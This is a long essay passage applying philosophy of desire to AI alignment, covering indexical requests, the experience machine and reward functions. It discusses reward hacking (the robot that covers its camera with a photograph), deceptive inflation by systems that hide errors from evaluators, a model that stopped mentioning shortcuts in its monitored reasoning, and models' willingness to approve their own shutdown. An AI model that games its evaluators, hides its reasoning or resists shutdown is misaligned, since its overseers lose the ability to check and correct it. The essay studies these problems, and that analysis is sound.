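"This water" is ambiguous in a similar way. A woman who tastes the mineral water in a restaurant and says "I'd like this water at home" means the kind of water, not the water in her glass. If she sends a bottle from her kitchen tap to a laboratory and asks what is in this water, she means the sample. If the laboratory tests a neighbour's bottle by mistake, it hasn't done what she wanted, even if the result happens to be true of hers too. But she wants the test only to find out about her pipes, so another bottle from the same tap would do.

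Now suppose she keeps a small bottle of water that her grandmother brought home from the River Jordan. She just wants to keep it, and no other water will do. The chemical difference between H2O and XYZ doesn't determine which water she wants, because she cares where this particular water has been. If a cleaner spills it and refills the bottle from the tap, she no longer has what she wanted to keep, even if she never finds out.

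## How should an assistant take over a person's "I", "my" and "now"?

A woman makes herself coffee every morning, and her household robot learns from this that she wants coffee. It should now make coffee for her, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to criticise a simple method for giving machines human values. The machine watches a person, works out which reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) would explain her behaviour, and then acts on the same function. Working out the function is called inverse reinforcement learning. Even if the robot learns the function perfectly, acting on it would mean seeking coffee for itself.

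We can see why with the function u(w, i, t) that we used for Ann and Bob. Let it be 1 if i gets coffee soon after t, and 0 otherwise. In a world w₁ where the woman gets the coffee,

u(w₁, woman, t) = 1 and u(w₁, robot, t) = 0.

A robot that copies the function and puts itself in the place of i will therefore want the coffee for itself. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post by Wei Dai, compares a pointer to oneself with a file offset, a number that gives the position of some data in a file. On another computer with different files, the same number leads to different data.

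Copying would be harmless if the robot had learned a function that scores worlds by whether this particular woman has coffee. It goes wrong only when the function refers to "whoever I am", as many human desires seem to.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solve the problem by giving the robot one fixed objective, which is to maximise the human's reward. They describe a game with two players, a human and a robot. At each step both players see the state of the world s and choose an action, and both then receive the same payoff,

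R(s, a_human, a_robot; θ).

Here θ stands for what the human wants. She knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. If she wants coffee for herself, the robot gets no reward for keeping the coffee, and it can get more reward by finding out whether she takes milk.

This settles who benefits, but the game has only one human, who always knows what she wants and never changes her mind. The game also doesn't specify what θ contains, such as which people she means by "my family".

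### Re-indexing a request

Re-indexing means keeping the "I", "my" and "now" in a person's desire tied to that person when another agent acts on it. For a request such as "wake me at seven tomorrow", it takes four steps:

1. Find the indexicals, including those the speaker left out. This request contains "me" and "tomorrow", and "seven" presumably means seven by the clocks here.
2. Fix the person and the time. "Me" is whoever made the request, and "tomorrow" is the day after she made it, even if the assistant reads it a day late.
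3. Decide whether each expression is pinned to what it refers to now or follows a role that something else could fill later.
4. Restate the desire so that it doesn't depend on who reads it, and act on it: "Sound the alarm on her phone at 07:00 London time on 4 March."

The third step is the difficult one, because grammar doesn't settle it. In "keep my family's water clean", "my" clearly refers to the woman. But after her divorce, the assistant still has to choose between the pinned reading, which includes the filter in Daniel's flat, and the role reading, which includes her adopted son.

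The assistant should ask her which she meant, but it needn't put everything off until she answers. Testing the son's water costs little and she is unlikely to object, so it can do that at once. Cancelling Daniel's filter could leave him drinking lead, so it should wait before doing that. (Daniel may not want his former wife's assistant in his kitchen. Whatever she wants, he can refuse.)

The reason for a request often shows which reading is right. Suppose the woman lives in London and has a standing request, "wake me at seven". She flies to New York, where the clocks are five hours behind:

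| Why she gets up at seven | When the alarm should go off in New York |
| --- | --- |
| To have breakfast before work | 7 a.m. |
| To join a call that starts at half past seven in London | 2 a.m. |
| To take a tablet every 24 hours | 2 a.m. |

"Seven" means seven o'clock New York time in the first case and seven o'clock London time in the other two. In all three, "me" refers to her, and she is in New York, so an alarm on the bedside speaker in London would be useless. The local time at the data centre where the assistant runs never matters.

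### Can language models tell whose "I" it is?

An assistant built on a language model may have to carry out the first two steps from text alone. *Un-considering Contextual Information* (Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz, 2025) tests this with the English Indexical Dataset. In "Peter says that I am smart", "I" refers to the speaker, but in "Peter says, 'I am smart'", it refers to Peter. The dataset has 100 sentences for each of four words. Each sentence appears with and without quotation marks, and after each of two background stories, which makes 1,600 questions. Only the quotation marks determine the right answer. The stories are meant to mislead, for example by describing Peter as arrogant, so that he seems likely to be praising himself.

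The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3:

| Word | Without quotation marks | Inside quotation marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | 99% right on average | Above 94% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 89% for Claude, as low as 17% for DeepSeek |
| you | 92% for Gemini, lower for the others | Worse for every model |
| here | Above 96% with one kind of story, below 2% with the other | Better overall, but uneven |
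| tomorrow | Mostly right | Mostly wrong |

The models did well on unquoted "tomorrow" only because they nearly always counted from the speaker's day, whether or not the word was in quotation marks. An assistant with this habit could set an alarm for the wrong day if someone forwarded it an old message saying "wake me at seven tomorrow". All four models date from 2024, so the scores may not hold for current models. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the researchers checked only a quarter of them by hand.

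In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell their own messages from other people's. They placed the same text in a conversation as the model's own message, as the user's, or as a system message, which normally carries the developer's instructions, and asked 25 open-weight models (models anyone can download) who had written it. Only seven recognised their own messages.

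Li and colleagues also had six of those seven models play a guessing game. A message says its writer is the setter, who thinks of a secret number. The model should reply "Go ahead" if it wrote the message and guess if the user did. Two of the six failed to switch roles reliably, although they could say who had written a message when asked directly. In the other four, overwriting a small part of the internal state that marks a message as the model's own made the models more likely to take the wrong role. It seems safer to have ordinary software attach a name and a date to every message than to rely on the model to keep track.

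### Copying people's concern for "us"

Phil Goetz, in *On my AI fable and the importance of de re de dicto*, worries about an AI that learns human values and adopts them as its own. Such an AI would notice that people care about human beings. According to Goetz, it could interpret this in three ways:

| Reading | What people care about | What an AI that copied them would care about |
| --- | --- | --- |
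| De re | Humans, that particular species | Humans |
| De dicto | Whatever fits a description, such as "the most intelligent beings" | Whatever fits it, possibly AIs |
| De se | "Us", their own kind | AIs |

In Goetz's fable, the humans justify their position by a description that the AIs fit better, so the AIs take over as custodians of life on Earth. But Goetz considers the de se reading, on which people value their own kind as their own, the most likely. It would be a strange coincidence if the one species people picked out just happened to be theirs, and evolution would favour concern for one's own kind. An AI that accurately copied human values might then favour its own kind and treat people as people treat cattle.

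The argument depends on three claims: that human concern is de se, that the AI learns this, and that the AI then puts itself in the human's place. The first is doubtful in general, since the woman cares about Ruth in particular, and some people care a great deal about whales. But for a system trained to serve people, the third claim fails. When the system re-indexes a human's "us", the word still refers to humans, so the de se and de re readings have the same beneficiaries. A commenter similarly argues that an AI using inverse reinforcement learning would infer that a person reaching for a cookie wants one, but would not want one itself unless somebody deliberately built it differently.

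Goetz replies that a system can't serve people well unless it knows why they want things. To judge when to fetch someone a cookie, it has to know whether she is hungry and whether cookies are bad for her. That is true, but the system can learn her reasons without adopting them.

Goetz also points out that people often want an AI to do what they would do, in which case the "I" should pass to the machine. A man who washes up every evening would probably be happy for a robot to do it, but if he is training for a marathon, the robot can't run it for him. The assistant therefore has to work out whether the person cares about doing the task themselves. Even when the assistant takes over a task, the person is still the one it should benefit.

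Finally, Goetz doubts that a rational agent could keep promoting values it disagrees with. The robot in the cooperative game has no other values, so it has no basis for disagreement. We can be less sure of this with a real system, which may understand that a person's "us" means humans and still not be motivated to help them. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* suggests that indexicality may be one of the two biggest problems in aligning a highly capable AI. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents favoured their own group over another group of agents, roughly as we would expect from a copied "us", but stopped when the researchers described the other group as human.

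### "Our ancestors"

Language models first learn to predict text written mostly by humans, so it isn't surprising that they pick up the human "we". *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for the AI company Anthropic, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses phrases such as "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. The paper explains that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Because the model draws on human characters to play this part, the Assistant sometimes talks as if it were literally human. Few of the characters it draws on seem to be AI narrators. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that in 42,500 continuations sampled from a small model without the later training, an AI spoke of itself in the first person only 62 times.

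*Why Do LLMs Think They Are Human?*, by an individual researcher, measures how often models count themselves among humans. The researcher asked 11 models questions on ten topics, such as dreaming and jealousy, and reviewed 2,200 answers. GPT-4o counted itself as human in 26 per cent of its answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 94.5 per cent. The wording mattered a lot, with an average of 85 per cent for questions like "Why do we dream?" and 50 per cent for questions that mentioned nobody. One person judged all the answers, and some were ambiguous. When the question says "we", a model may also just be repeating the user's phrasing without meaning to include itself.

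Taken literally, "our ancestors" is a failure to re-index, because the assistant has no human ancestors. But the phrase is little evidence of whom the assistant would try to benefit, and a "we" that includes humans is not really what Goetz fears. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes from nine evaluations that models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly describe AI assistants in general. A model's choice of pronoun is probably even weaker evidence about its goals than those descriptions are.

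### Several people who say "me"

Suppose Ann and Bob share an assistant, and each writes "get me the last seat". Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that chat formats usually have a single role for "the user", so developers put everyone's messages into it. Re-indexing keeps the two desires apart as long as each message still carries its sender's name, but without the names nobody can tell who "me" is.

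The assistant can now see that the desires conflict, but re-indexing doesn't tell it who should win. Yang and colleagues represent the assistant's task as maximising a weighted sum,

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …,

where each U is one user's utility and someone else sets the weights, for instance through a company's rules about seniority. The assistant must also obey fixed limits, such as not showing one user another's private data.

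In simulated workplaces where every message had a name on it, nearly all of the 26 models tested carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86 to 62 per cent, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol's from 94 to 87. GLM-5.3, the best model at arranging meetings, succeeded 80.1 per cent of the time. These tasks also require a model to weigh people's authority and chase missing replies, so the scores don't measure how many of the errors come from mixing up who wants what.

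"We" is harder still, because the speaker may not have decided whom it includes. A mother who says "we want clean water" at a school meeting could mean her family, the parents in the room or the whole town. Membership can also change. If Bob leaves the water committee, "book us a table for Friday" still includes him if the table is for a dinner with friends, but probably not if it is for a committee meeting.

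One person's "we" is also weak evidence of what the others want. If Ann writes "we don't want the pipes replaced", the assistant learns what Ann wants and what she believes Bob wants, or would like the assistant to believe he wants. It should hear from Bob before cancelling the plumber.

### Requests from a past self

At twenty-five, a woman tells her assistant, "Don't let me give up my novel." At forty-five, she wants to give it up. "Me" refers to the same woman throughout, but what she wants has changed. Usually a new request replaces an old one. Here she made the old request because she expected to feel like quitting, so the assistant would let her down if it dropped the matter the first time she felt discouraged. But she was presumably worried about moments like that, not about a decision she might make after twenty years of thought. The assistant can remind her of what she said and then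 accept her answer.

Wei Dai discusses a similar choice for an imagined agent. The agent starts out caring about everyone, but each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation, so it becomes more and more selfish. It could freeze its values as they are now, or decide that the changes were mistakes and rewind them. If it rewound them all the way, it would no longer be selfish at all. Dai doesn't say which it should do. A person may decide to go back to her earlier values, but an assistant shouldn't decide this for her, because it could nearly always find some earlier version of her who would have agreed with the assistant.

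### One assistant in many copies

In the discussion below the post, Dai describes an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist hopes the copy will choose the two units, since both copies are its future selves. But the copy is an egoist too, so it will take the one unit for itself.

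Similarly, if a developer tells every copy of an assistant to "serve my user", Ann's copy and Bob's copy will compete for the last seat even though their instructions are identical. If the instruction is "serve Ann", all the copies will work for Ann. Notes passed between copies need the same care. Suppose one copy writes "I promised to wake her at seven" and another takes over. The new copy should read "I" as whoever now has the role, so that it keeps the promise. "Her" should still refer to the same woman, and the note should name her because the new copy may also be dealing with other people.

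A model's idea of what "I" covers can affect its decisions too. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five models to identify with different things, such as their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), their running process or their goal. Before training, the models called an identical copy "me" in fewer than 1 per cent of answers. Afterwards, versions that identified with their weights did so in 70 per cent, and those that identified with a running process never did.

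Hao and Ho then asked the models to approve a plan to shut them down and give their work to a substitute that would do it equally well. The versions that identified with their weights approved 74 per cent of the time when the substitute was an identical copy, but only 18 per cent when it was an unrelated model. The original models approved 47 per cent of the time for the copy and 58 per cent for the unrelated model. The woman who wants to be up at seven doesn't care which system sounds her alarm, so an assistant acting for her has no reason to prefer its own copy.

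## Do we want things to be so, or only to seem so?

Some desires are about a person's own experiences. A man with a headache wants to stop feeling pain, and people on a rollercoaster want to seem to be in danger without being in any. Someone could hold that all desires are like this, so that when the woman asks for clean water, she really wants a clear glass, a fresh taste and the feeling that Ruth is safe. Alternatively, she wants the water itself to be clean, and its look and taste matter to her mainly as evidence. A new pipe keeps lead out of her water whether or not she knows about it, whereas an alarm is no use to her unless she hears it.

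An assistant needs to know which, because appearances are often cheaper. A forged laboratory report costs less than a plumber.

Content externalism ties what people want to things outside their heads, but it doesn't imply that they want things to be so rather than only to seem so. A desire about one's own experiences also has a content, and externalism applies to it in the same way. Suppose Oscar wants to seem to be swimming in water. An externalist can say that he wants to seem to be swimming in H2O, while his twin wants to seem to be swimming in XYZ. A good enough illusion would satisfy them both, even if neither liquid were present. An internalist can say that Oscar wants the liquid around him to be clean, which no illusion would achieve. Externalists and internalists disagree about what fixes the content of a desire, which is a separate question from whether that content concerns the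 world or the person's experiences.

### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes on her brain would think she was making a friend or writing a great novel, and would not remember she was in the tank. Nozick thinks most of us would refuse to use it, because we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be people of a certain sort, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly.

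Nozick (1989) describes a man who is happy because he thinks that his wife is faithful, his children love him and the critics admire his work. They are all pretending, and he will never find out. He takes pleasure in these things because he thinks they are real, but "he wants them to be so".

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Matthew Silverstein replied that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine. Even if that is true, it concerns where desires come from. The woman may have learned to care about clean water because dirty water once made her ill, but she could still want the water itself to be clean.

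### What people choose

Most people refuse Nozick's offer, though not always for his reasons. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed four classes of first-year students, with one scenario on each sheet. Of the 79 who read Nozick's version, 66 chose reality. But about a third of those who refused seemed to doubt that the machine would work as described, and some said it would be depressing to come out every two years.

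People may also prefer to stay where they are. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he told some of them nothing about their real lives, some that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and some that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

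Weijers tried to remove the influence of familiarity with a story about a stranger called Boris. Boris has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and Weijers asked the students which would be best for him. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gave 81 people recruited online a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way.

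| The choice | Chose real life |
| --- | --- |
| Your present life, or Nozick's machine | 84% |
| You are in the machine: stay, or leave for a life you know nothing about | 54% |
| You are in the machine: stay, or leave for prison | 13% |
| You are in the machine: stay, or leave for a millionaire's life in Monaco | 50% |
| Boris: a real life, or a much more enjoyable one in the machine | 45.5% |
| Boris: a real life, or an equally happy one in the machine | 90% |

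De Brigard concluded that people want to keep the life they know, whether or not it is real. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) maintains this view, pointing out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. Attachment to the familiar surely explains some of the answers, but it can't explain the gap between prison and Monaco, because in both cases the students imagined that they were already in the machine. The groups were also small, and only 24 students considered the prison. Wanting to keep a familiar life needn't be irrational, either. *Experience machine experiments* describes Basil Smith's suggestion that people stay because they don't want to lose their existing relationships.

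Weijers's results point to a mixture of causes as well. Support for the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's version and the story about Boris. About 16 of those points came from removing distracting details, 12 from choosing for a stranger, and 12 from Boris's divided past.

Rowland has a simpler explanation for much of the table, which is that people care about both pleasure and reality, and enough pleasure can outweigh reality. If so, choosing the machine doesn't show that someone cares only about experiences. When both options offered equal happiness, 73 of Rowland's 81 subjects chose reality. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

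The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland's subjects couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, but when Rowland asked them to explain their choices, only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A better objection is that choosing reality in this version meant giving up nothing, so even someone who only suspected that it mattered should choose it. The survey therefore doesn't show how much people care about reality. But if they wanted only experiences, most of them should have found the two lives equally good.

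A study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven suggests that people mind losing touch with the world more than they mind unearned pleasure. In their survey, 29 per cent accepted the experience machine, but 53 per cent accepted a pill that would make them feel just as good without changing their perception of the world. Part of the difference may be due to pills being more familiar than tanks. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* presents evidence that philosophers, despite their training, are prone to the same biases as everyone else on these questions.

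All these surveys are about well-being, so they tell people to set aside their families and other dependents, which some people can't do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts answers such as "I cannot ignore my husband and son" as failures to follow the instructions, which is fair for a question about well-being. But someone who gives this answer wants certain people to be all right, and knows that the machine would only make them seem so. Such an answer is better evidence of what people want than most of the answers that follow the instructions.

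Suppose Ruth's mother has to choose between two futures. In one, Ruth is safe abroad, but her mother believes Ruth is dying. In the other, Ruth is dying, but her mother gets cheerful letters forged in Ruth's name. The mother would be much happier in the second future, but it is hard to imagine many parents choosing it.

### Does a fulfilled desire do any good if nobody notices?

According to the desire theory of well-being, a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. Heathwood counts in the theory's favour that the experience machine threatens it less directly than it threatens hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us. If people want real friends, the machine leaves that desire unfulfilled.

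*The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017) argues that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also a serious problem for the desire theory. For example, a few people want to plug in, and the theory seems to imply that they would be better off if they did. The paper also discusses whether someone who accepts the theory should want to acquire a desire to plug in, since it would be very easy to fulfil. Both objections concern what is good for people, and they give us no reason to think that those who refuse the machine secretly want only experiences.

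According to *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, a fulfilled desire benefits a person only while she is aware that it is fulfilled. The paper describes an author in a repressive country who wants nothing more than for people in his field to read his book. A friend smuggles the manuscript abroad and publishes it to great acclaim, but the author never finds out. It is hard to believe that this has made his life better. The paper also compares a person whose desires are all fulfilled, but who thinks none of them are, with a person who thinks all his desires are fulfilled when none are. Neither seems well off.

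Another argument is that if knowing made no difference to well-being, people should gladly accept a dollar to forget that their desires had been fulfilled. One could reply that people usually also want to know how things turned out, and forgetting would frustrate that desire. The paper responds with the example of a dog that wants its owner to be home while he is hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it can't want to know that he is home, yet it seems no better off until it finds him. But perhaps the dog wants its owner's company, which it doesn't have while he is hiding.

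Whether or not the awareness requirement is right, the author did not merely want to hear that he had readers. The requirement is worth debating only because a desire can be fulfilled without the person knowing. If it is right, an assistant that replaces the woman's lead pipe should also tell her so in terms she understands. According to the paper, she has to be aware of the result under the same description under which she wanted it. If she wants clean water and is told the number of micrograms of lead per litre, she may not realise that she has got it.

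### Scoring the picture or scoring the room

Anyone who gives a machine a utility function has to make the same choice between how things are and how they seem. Suppose that a robot has to clean a room, and that it can check the result only through a camera on the wall. Let h be the history of everything the robot has observed and done. An observation-based utility function scores the observations in h directly. A state-based one, U(s), scores the state s that the room is in. The robot can't observe s, so it has to work out from h how likely each state is, and take an average:

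V(h) = Σₛ P(s | h) × U(s).

The robot can try to clean the room, which works 80 per cent of the time, or it can hang a photograph of a clean room in front of the lens:

| Act | Chance that the camera shows a clean room | Chance that the room is clean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean the room | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hang up the photograph | 1 | 0 |

One possible utility function is 1 when the camera shows a clean room and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 when the room is clean and 0 otherwise. Cleaning scores 0.8 under both, but the photograph scores 1 under the first and 0 under the second. The robot has the same beliefs in both cases, including the correct belief that the room behind the photograph is dirty, so teaching it more about rooms would not change its choice under the first function.

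A state-based utility still gives the robot a reason to look at the camera. Say that it has finished cleaning, which works 80 per cent of the time, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a child has stuck the photograph over the lens. The camera will show a clean room if the cleaning worked (0.8), or if it failed and the photograph is up (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). So if the robot looks and sees a clean room, the chance that the room is clean rises from 80 per cent to 0.8 / 0.82, or about 98 per cent.

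We can mix the two utilities, with weight λ on how the room looks and 1 − λ on how it is. Cleaning scores 0.8 whatever λ is, and the photograph scores λ, so the photograph scores higher only if λ is above 0.8. If cleaning worked 30 per cent of the time, the photograph would score higher whenever λ was above 0.3. The worse the real option is, the less someone has to care about appearances to choose the apparent one, which may be why so few of De Brigard's students chose prison.

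Sometimes people care only about how things seem. A woman joining a video call may not care whether her room is tidy, as long as it looks tidy to her colleagues. A state-based utility can represent this preference, because what the camera shows is part of the state of the world. But an observation-based utility has to give the same score to any two rooms that produce the same observations, so it can't represent a preference for a room that is tidy over one that only looks tidy.

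### The delusion box

In 2011, the AI researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a general version of the photograph, which they called the delusion box. The box sits between an agent and its surroundings, and the agent can program it to change what the agent observes in any way. Ring and Orseau argued that a sufficiently capable agent would use the box if it was built to maximise a reward signal, to reach a goal defined by its observations, or to predict its observations correctly. In each case, the agent could feed itself whatever observations scored best. An agent built to gain knowledge would have little use for the box, because it would learn nothing from observations it had made up.

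In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a remedy he called model-based utility functions. The agent uses its history to learn a model of its environment, then calculates utility from the states in that model. When it considers hanging up the photograph, its current model predicts a dirty room behind a clean picture, and a dirty room scores 0.

This works only if the variables in the model stand for the right things. Suppose the robot has learned a model with a variable that was 1 whenever the room was clean and 0 whenever it was dirty. Its builders label the variable "clean" and base the utility function on it. But if nobody covered the lens while the robot was learning, a variable that tracked the camera's picture would have had the same values as one that tracked the room. If the builders have picked the one that tracks the picture, it will be 1 when the photograph goes up, and their state-based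 utility function will rate the photograph as highly as a clean room.

This can happen even when the robot's beliefs are correct, since another part of the model may correctly represent the dirty room. The builders have attached the utility to the wrong part. Proposals to treat human values as functions of latent variables, which a model infers from its data rather than observes, depend on someone choosing the right variables. Hibbard's remedy shows what form the utility function should have, but the builders must still find out which variable is about the room.

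### When the person sees only the picture

Developers of language models mostly don't write utility functions by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's attempts at a task, and training makes the system more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The people comparing the attempts may care about the state of the world, but they have to judge it from what they can see.

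Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what a system learns from them in that case. Let G(s) be how good a state s really is by the person's own standards, let O(s) be what she sees of it, and let B(s′ | O(s)) be how likely she then thinks it is that the true state is s′. Standard training assumes that she sees everything. If she doesn't, it learns this instead of G:

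G_obs(s) = Σₛ′ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

Suppose that the woman judges the cleaning robot from the camera's pictures, and rewards it according to how good the state of the room looks to her. She wants the room to be clean, so the true value, G, is 1 for a clean room and 0 for a dirty one. When she sees a clean picture, she is 95 per cent sure that the room is clean. If the robot puts a photograph of a clean room in front of the camera, it earns 0.95, although the true value is 0. If it tries to clean, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time and earns 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 on average. Training will therefore favour the photograph, even though her desire was about the room.

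She can't prevent this by becoming more suspicious. If a clean picture leaves her only 50 per cent sure, cleaning earns 0.4 and the photograph earns 0.5. As long as the two look the same to her, the photograph earns more because it never fails. Suspicion does help in one of Lang and colleagues' examples, where an assistant that installs software can hide its error messages. A hidden error leaves a gap in the log, and if the user distrusts gaps enough, training no longer rewards the assistant for hiding errors.

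A system can earn a better score by making people overestimate its work, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. It can also put too much effort into looking good, which they call overjustification. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he has worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that, when the same events always look the same to the evaluator, a system must show at least one of these faults if training on her feedback leads it away from the truly best behaviour.

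Training could take her limited view into account, if the developers knew what she believed on seeing each picture. In simulations of four cases, this led to the best behaviour in three, although Lang and colleagues put one of those down to luck. It can't always work, because different desires can produce exactly the same feedback. When the woman sees a clean picture, she values it at

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.

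Someone who didn't care about clean rooms but valued a photograph placed over the lens at 19 would give the picture the same value, since 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 19 = 0.95. Comparing more pictures can't show which of these people the robot is working for, but she could settle the matter by walking into the room.

The function B is also hard to specify, because nobody forms beliefs about every detail of what a system has done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore models evaluators' beliefs about the features that matter to them, such as whether the floor is clean. The aim is to learn what evaluators want even when some of those beliefs are false.

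Training a model on what evaluators can see may also make what they see worse evidence. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can read it for signs of shortcuts, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the training put pressure on this reasoning too. According to the passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), talk of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

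In a comparable run where the scorer had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the silence. It was only one small run, and Google had to infer the shortcuts from features of the solutions. But anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving.

The same could happen with the cleaning robot. If the woman has a second camera, she should use it to check on the robot and keep that camera's pictures out of the robot's training. If they counted towards the score, the robot would be rewarded for hanging a photograph in front of that lens as well.

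## What makes a desire a desire for one thing and not another?

The cleaning robot's builders couldn't tell whether their variable stood for the room or for the camera's picture of it, because the two had always matched while the robot was learning. Animals' desires can be unclear in the same way. Suppose a rat presses a lever for sugar water. One day the experimenter fills the bottle with saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. The rat presses just as eagerly, drinks, and walks off just as content. Did it want sugar, sweetness, calories, or sugar-or-saccharin? Different drinks would fulfil each of these desires:

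| If the rat wants | Sugar water | Saccharin water | Water with a new calorie-free sweetener | Sugar solution piped into its stomach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| to drink sugar | yes | no | no | no |
| to drink sugar or saccharin | yes | yes | no | no |
| to taste something sweet | yes | yes | yes | no |
| to take in calories | yes | no | no | yes |

The rat's desire could be indeterminate in three ways:

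- Between alternatives. Sugar and saccharin are different substances, and either will do, so the desire could be for one of them or for both.
- Between near and distant links in a chain. Sugar touches the tongue, nerves fire, the rat tastes sweetness, and later there is more glucose in its blood. The desire could be for any of these.
- Between descriptions. A mouthful of sugar is also a mouthful of food and a mouthful of something sweet. Even if nobody had ever made saccharin, we could still ask under which of these descriptions the rat wants it.

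### The disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the first of these famous as a problem about belief. On the simplest causal theory, a mental representation is about whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The paper caused her "cat" representation, so on this theory the representation is about cats or crumpled paper, and neither she nor anyone else could ever be mistaken. The problem also arises when no one makes a mistake. If a friend's talk about his childhood dog reminds a man of his old cat, the talk causes the man's "cat" representation, but he isn't thinking about cats-or-talk-of-dogs.

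Papineau, in *Is Representation Rife?*, sets out the corresponding problem for desire. A desire is more closely tied to its effects than to its causes, but it can't simply be for whatever it brings about. If a rat that wants sugar presses the wrong lever and gets a shock, its desire has brought about the shock. The desire would then be for sugar or a shock, and no desire could ever go unfulfilled.

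### Whatever makes it go away

Bertrand Russell proposed a better theory in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). As Baumann explains in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, Russell thought that discomfort sets off behaviour, and that the desire is for the kind of state that ends that behaviour. On this theory, a rat looking for sugar doesn't want a shock, because a shock doesn't stop its search. Sugar and saccharin both stop it, so the rat wants either one.

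Ludwig Wittgenstein replied that if he wanted an apple and a punch in the stomach took away his appetite, Russell would have to say that he had wanted the punch. Griffin (2015) writes in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire* that this objection seems overwhelming, and that Russell had earlier used much the same argument against William James. Wittgenstein thought that a desire and its object are linked conceptually, so a man who wants an apple wants an apple, whatever later ends the desire. That seems right, but it doesn't explain what makes the rat's state a desire for sugar.

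In 1991 J. T. Whyte tried to repair Russell's theory by adding reinforcement. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, illustrates the repair with a man who gets hungry late at night. If he finds an all-night restaurant, his hunger goes away and he is more likely to go back there the next time. If he happens to watch a disgusting video, his hunger also goes away, but he won't look for another video the next time he is hungry. So he wanted the meal and not the video. (He might look for another video if he is trying to stop eating at night, but then it serves a different desire.)

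Saccharin passes this test too. Whyte saw this problem and discussed imitation cherries that taste exactly like real ones. He answered that the real object of a desire would still satisfy it however much the person's senses improved. On this view, a rat that would reject saccharin if it had a finer palate wants sugar, not saccharin.

Anandi Hattiangadi objects that we can't say what counts as an improvement unless we already know what the rat wants. Being able to see bacteria in the bottle, for example, would be no help. Shojaeenejad adds that sharper senses might change a desire instead of revealing it. Someone who learns about wine may stop wanting a cheap bottle that she really did want before.

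### Beliefs and desires in a circle

Whyte needed a theory of desire because he had used desires to explain belief. His theory of belief, success semantics, develops an idea of Frank Ramsey's. A belief that p is a state that tends to combine with desires to cause actions that would fulfil those desires if p were true. Papineau, who holds a related view, gives the example of someone who wants ice cream and goes to the fridge. Going to the fridge shows that he believes there is ice cream in it, even if his belief comes from a memory of what was there last week, so the theory allows for mistaken beliefs.

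True beliefs don't guarantee success. The rat may be right about where the sugar is but find the door jammed. Shojaeenejad borrows Bence Nanay's suggestion that the truth of a belief only has to make success more likely.

The natural way to extend the theory to desires is to say that a desire for O is a state that tends to combine with beliefs to cause actions that would bring about O if those beliefs were true. But now each kind of state gets its content from the other. Suppose the rat runs down the left arm of a maze:

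| The rat wants | The rat believes | Would going left fulfil the desire if the belief were true? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| to drink sugar | there is sugar to drink on the left | yes |
| to taste something sweet | there is something sweet on the left | yes |
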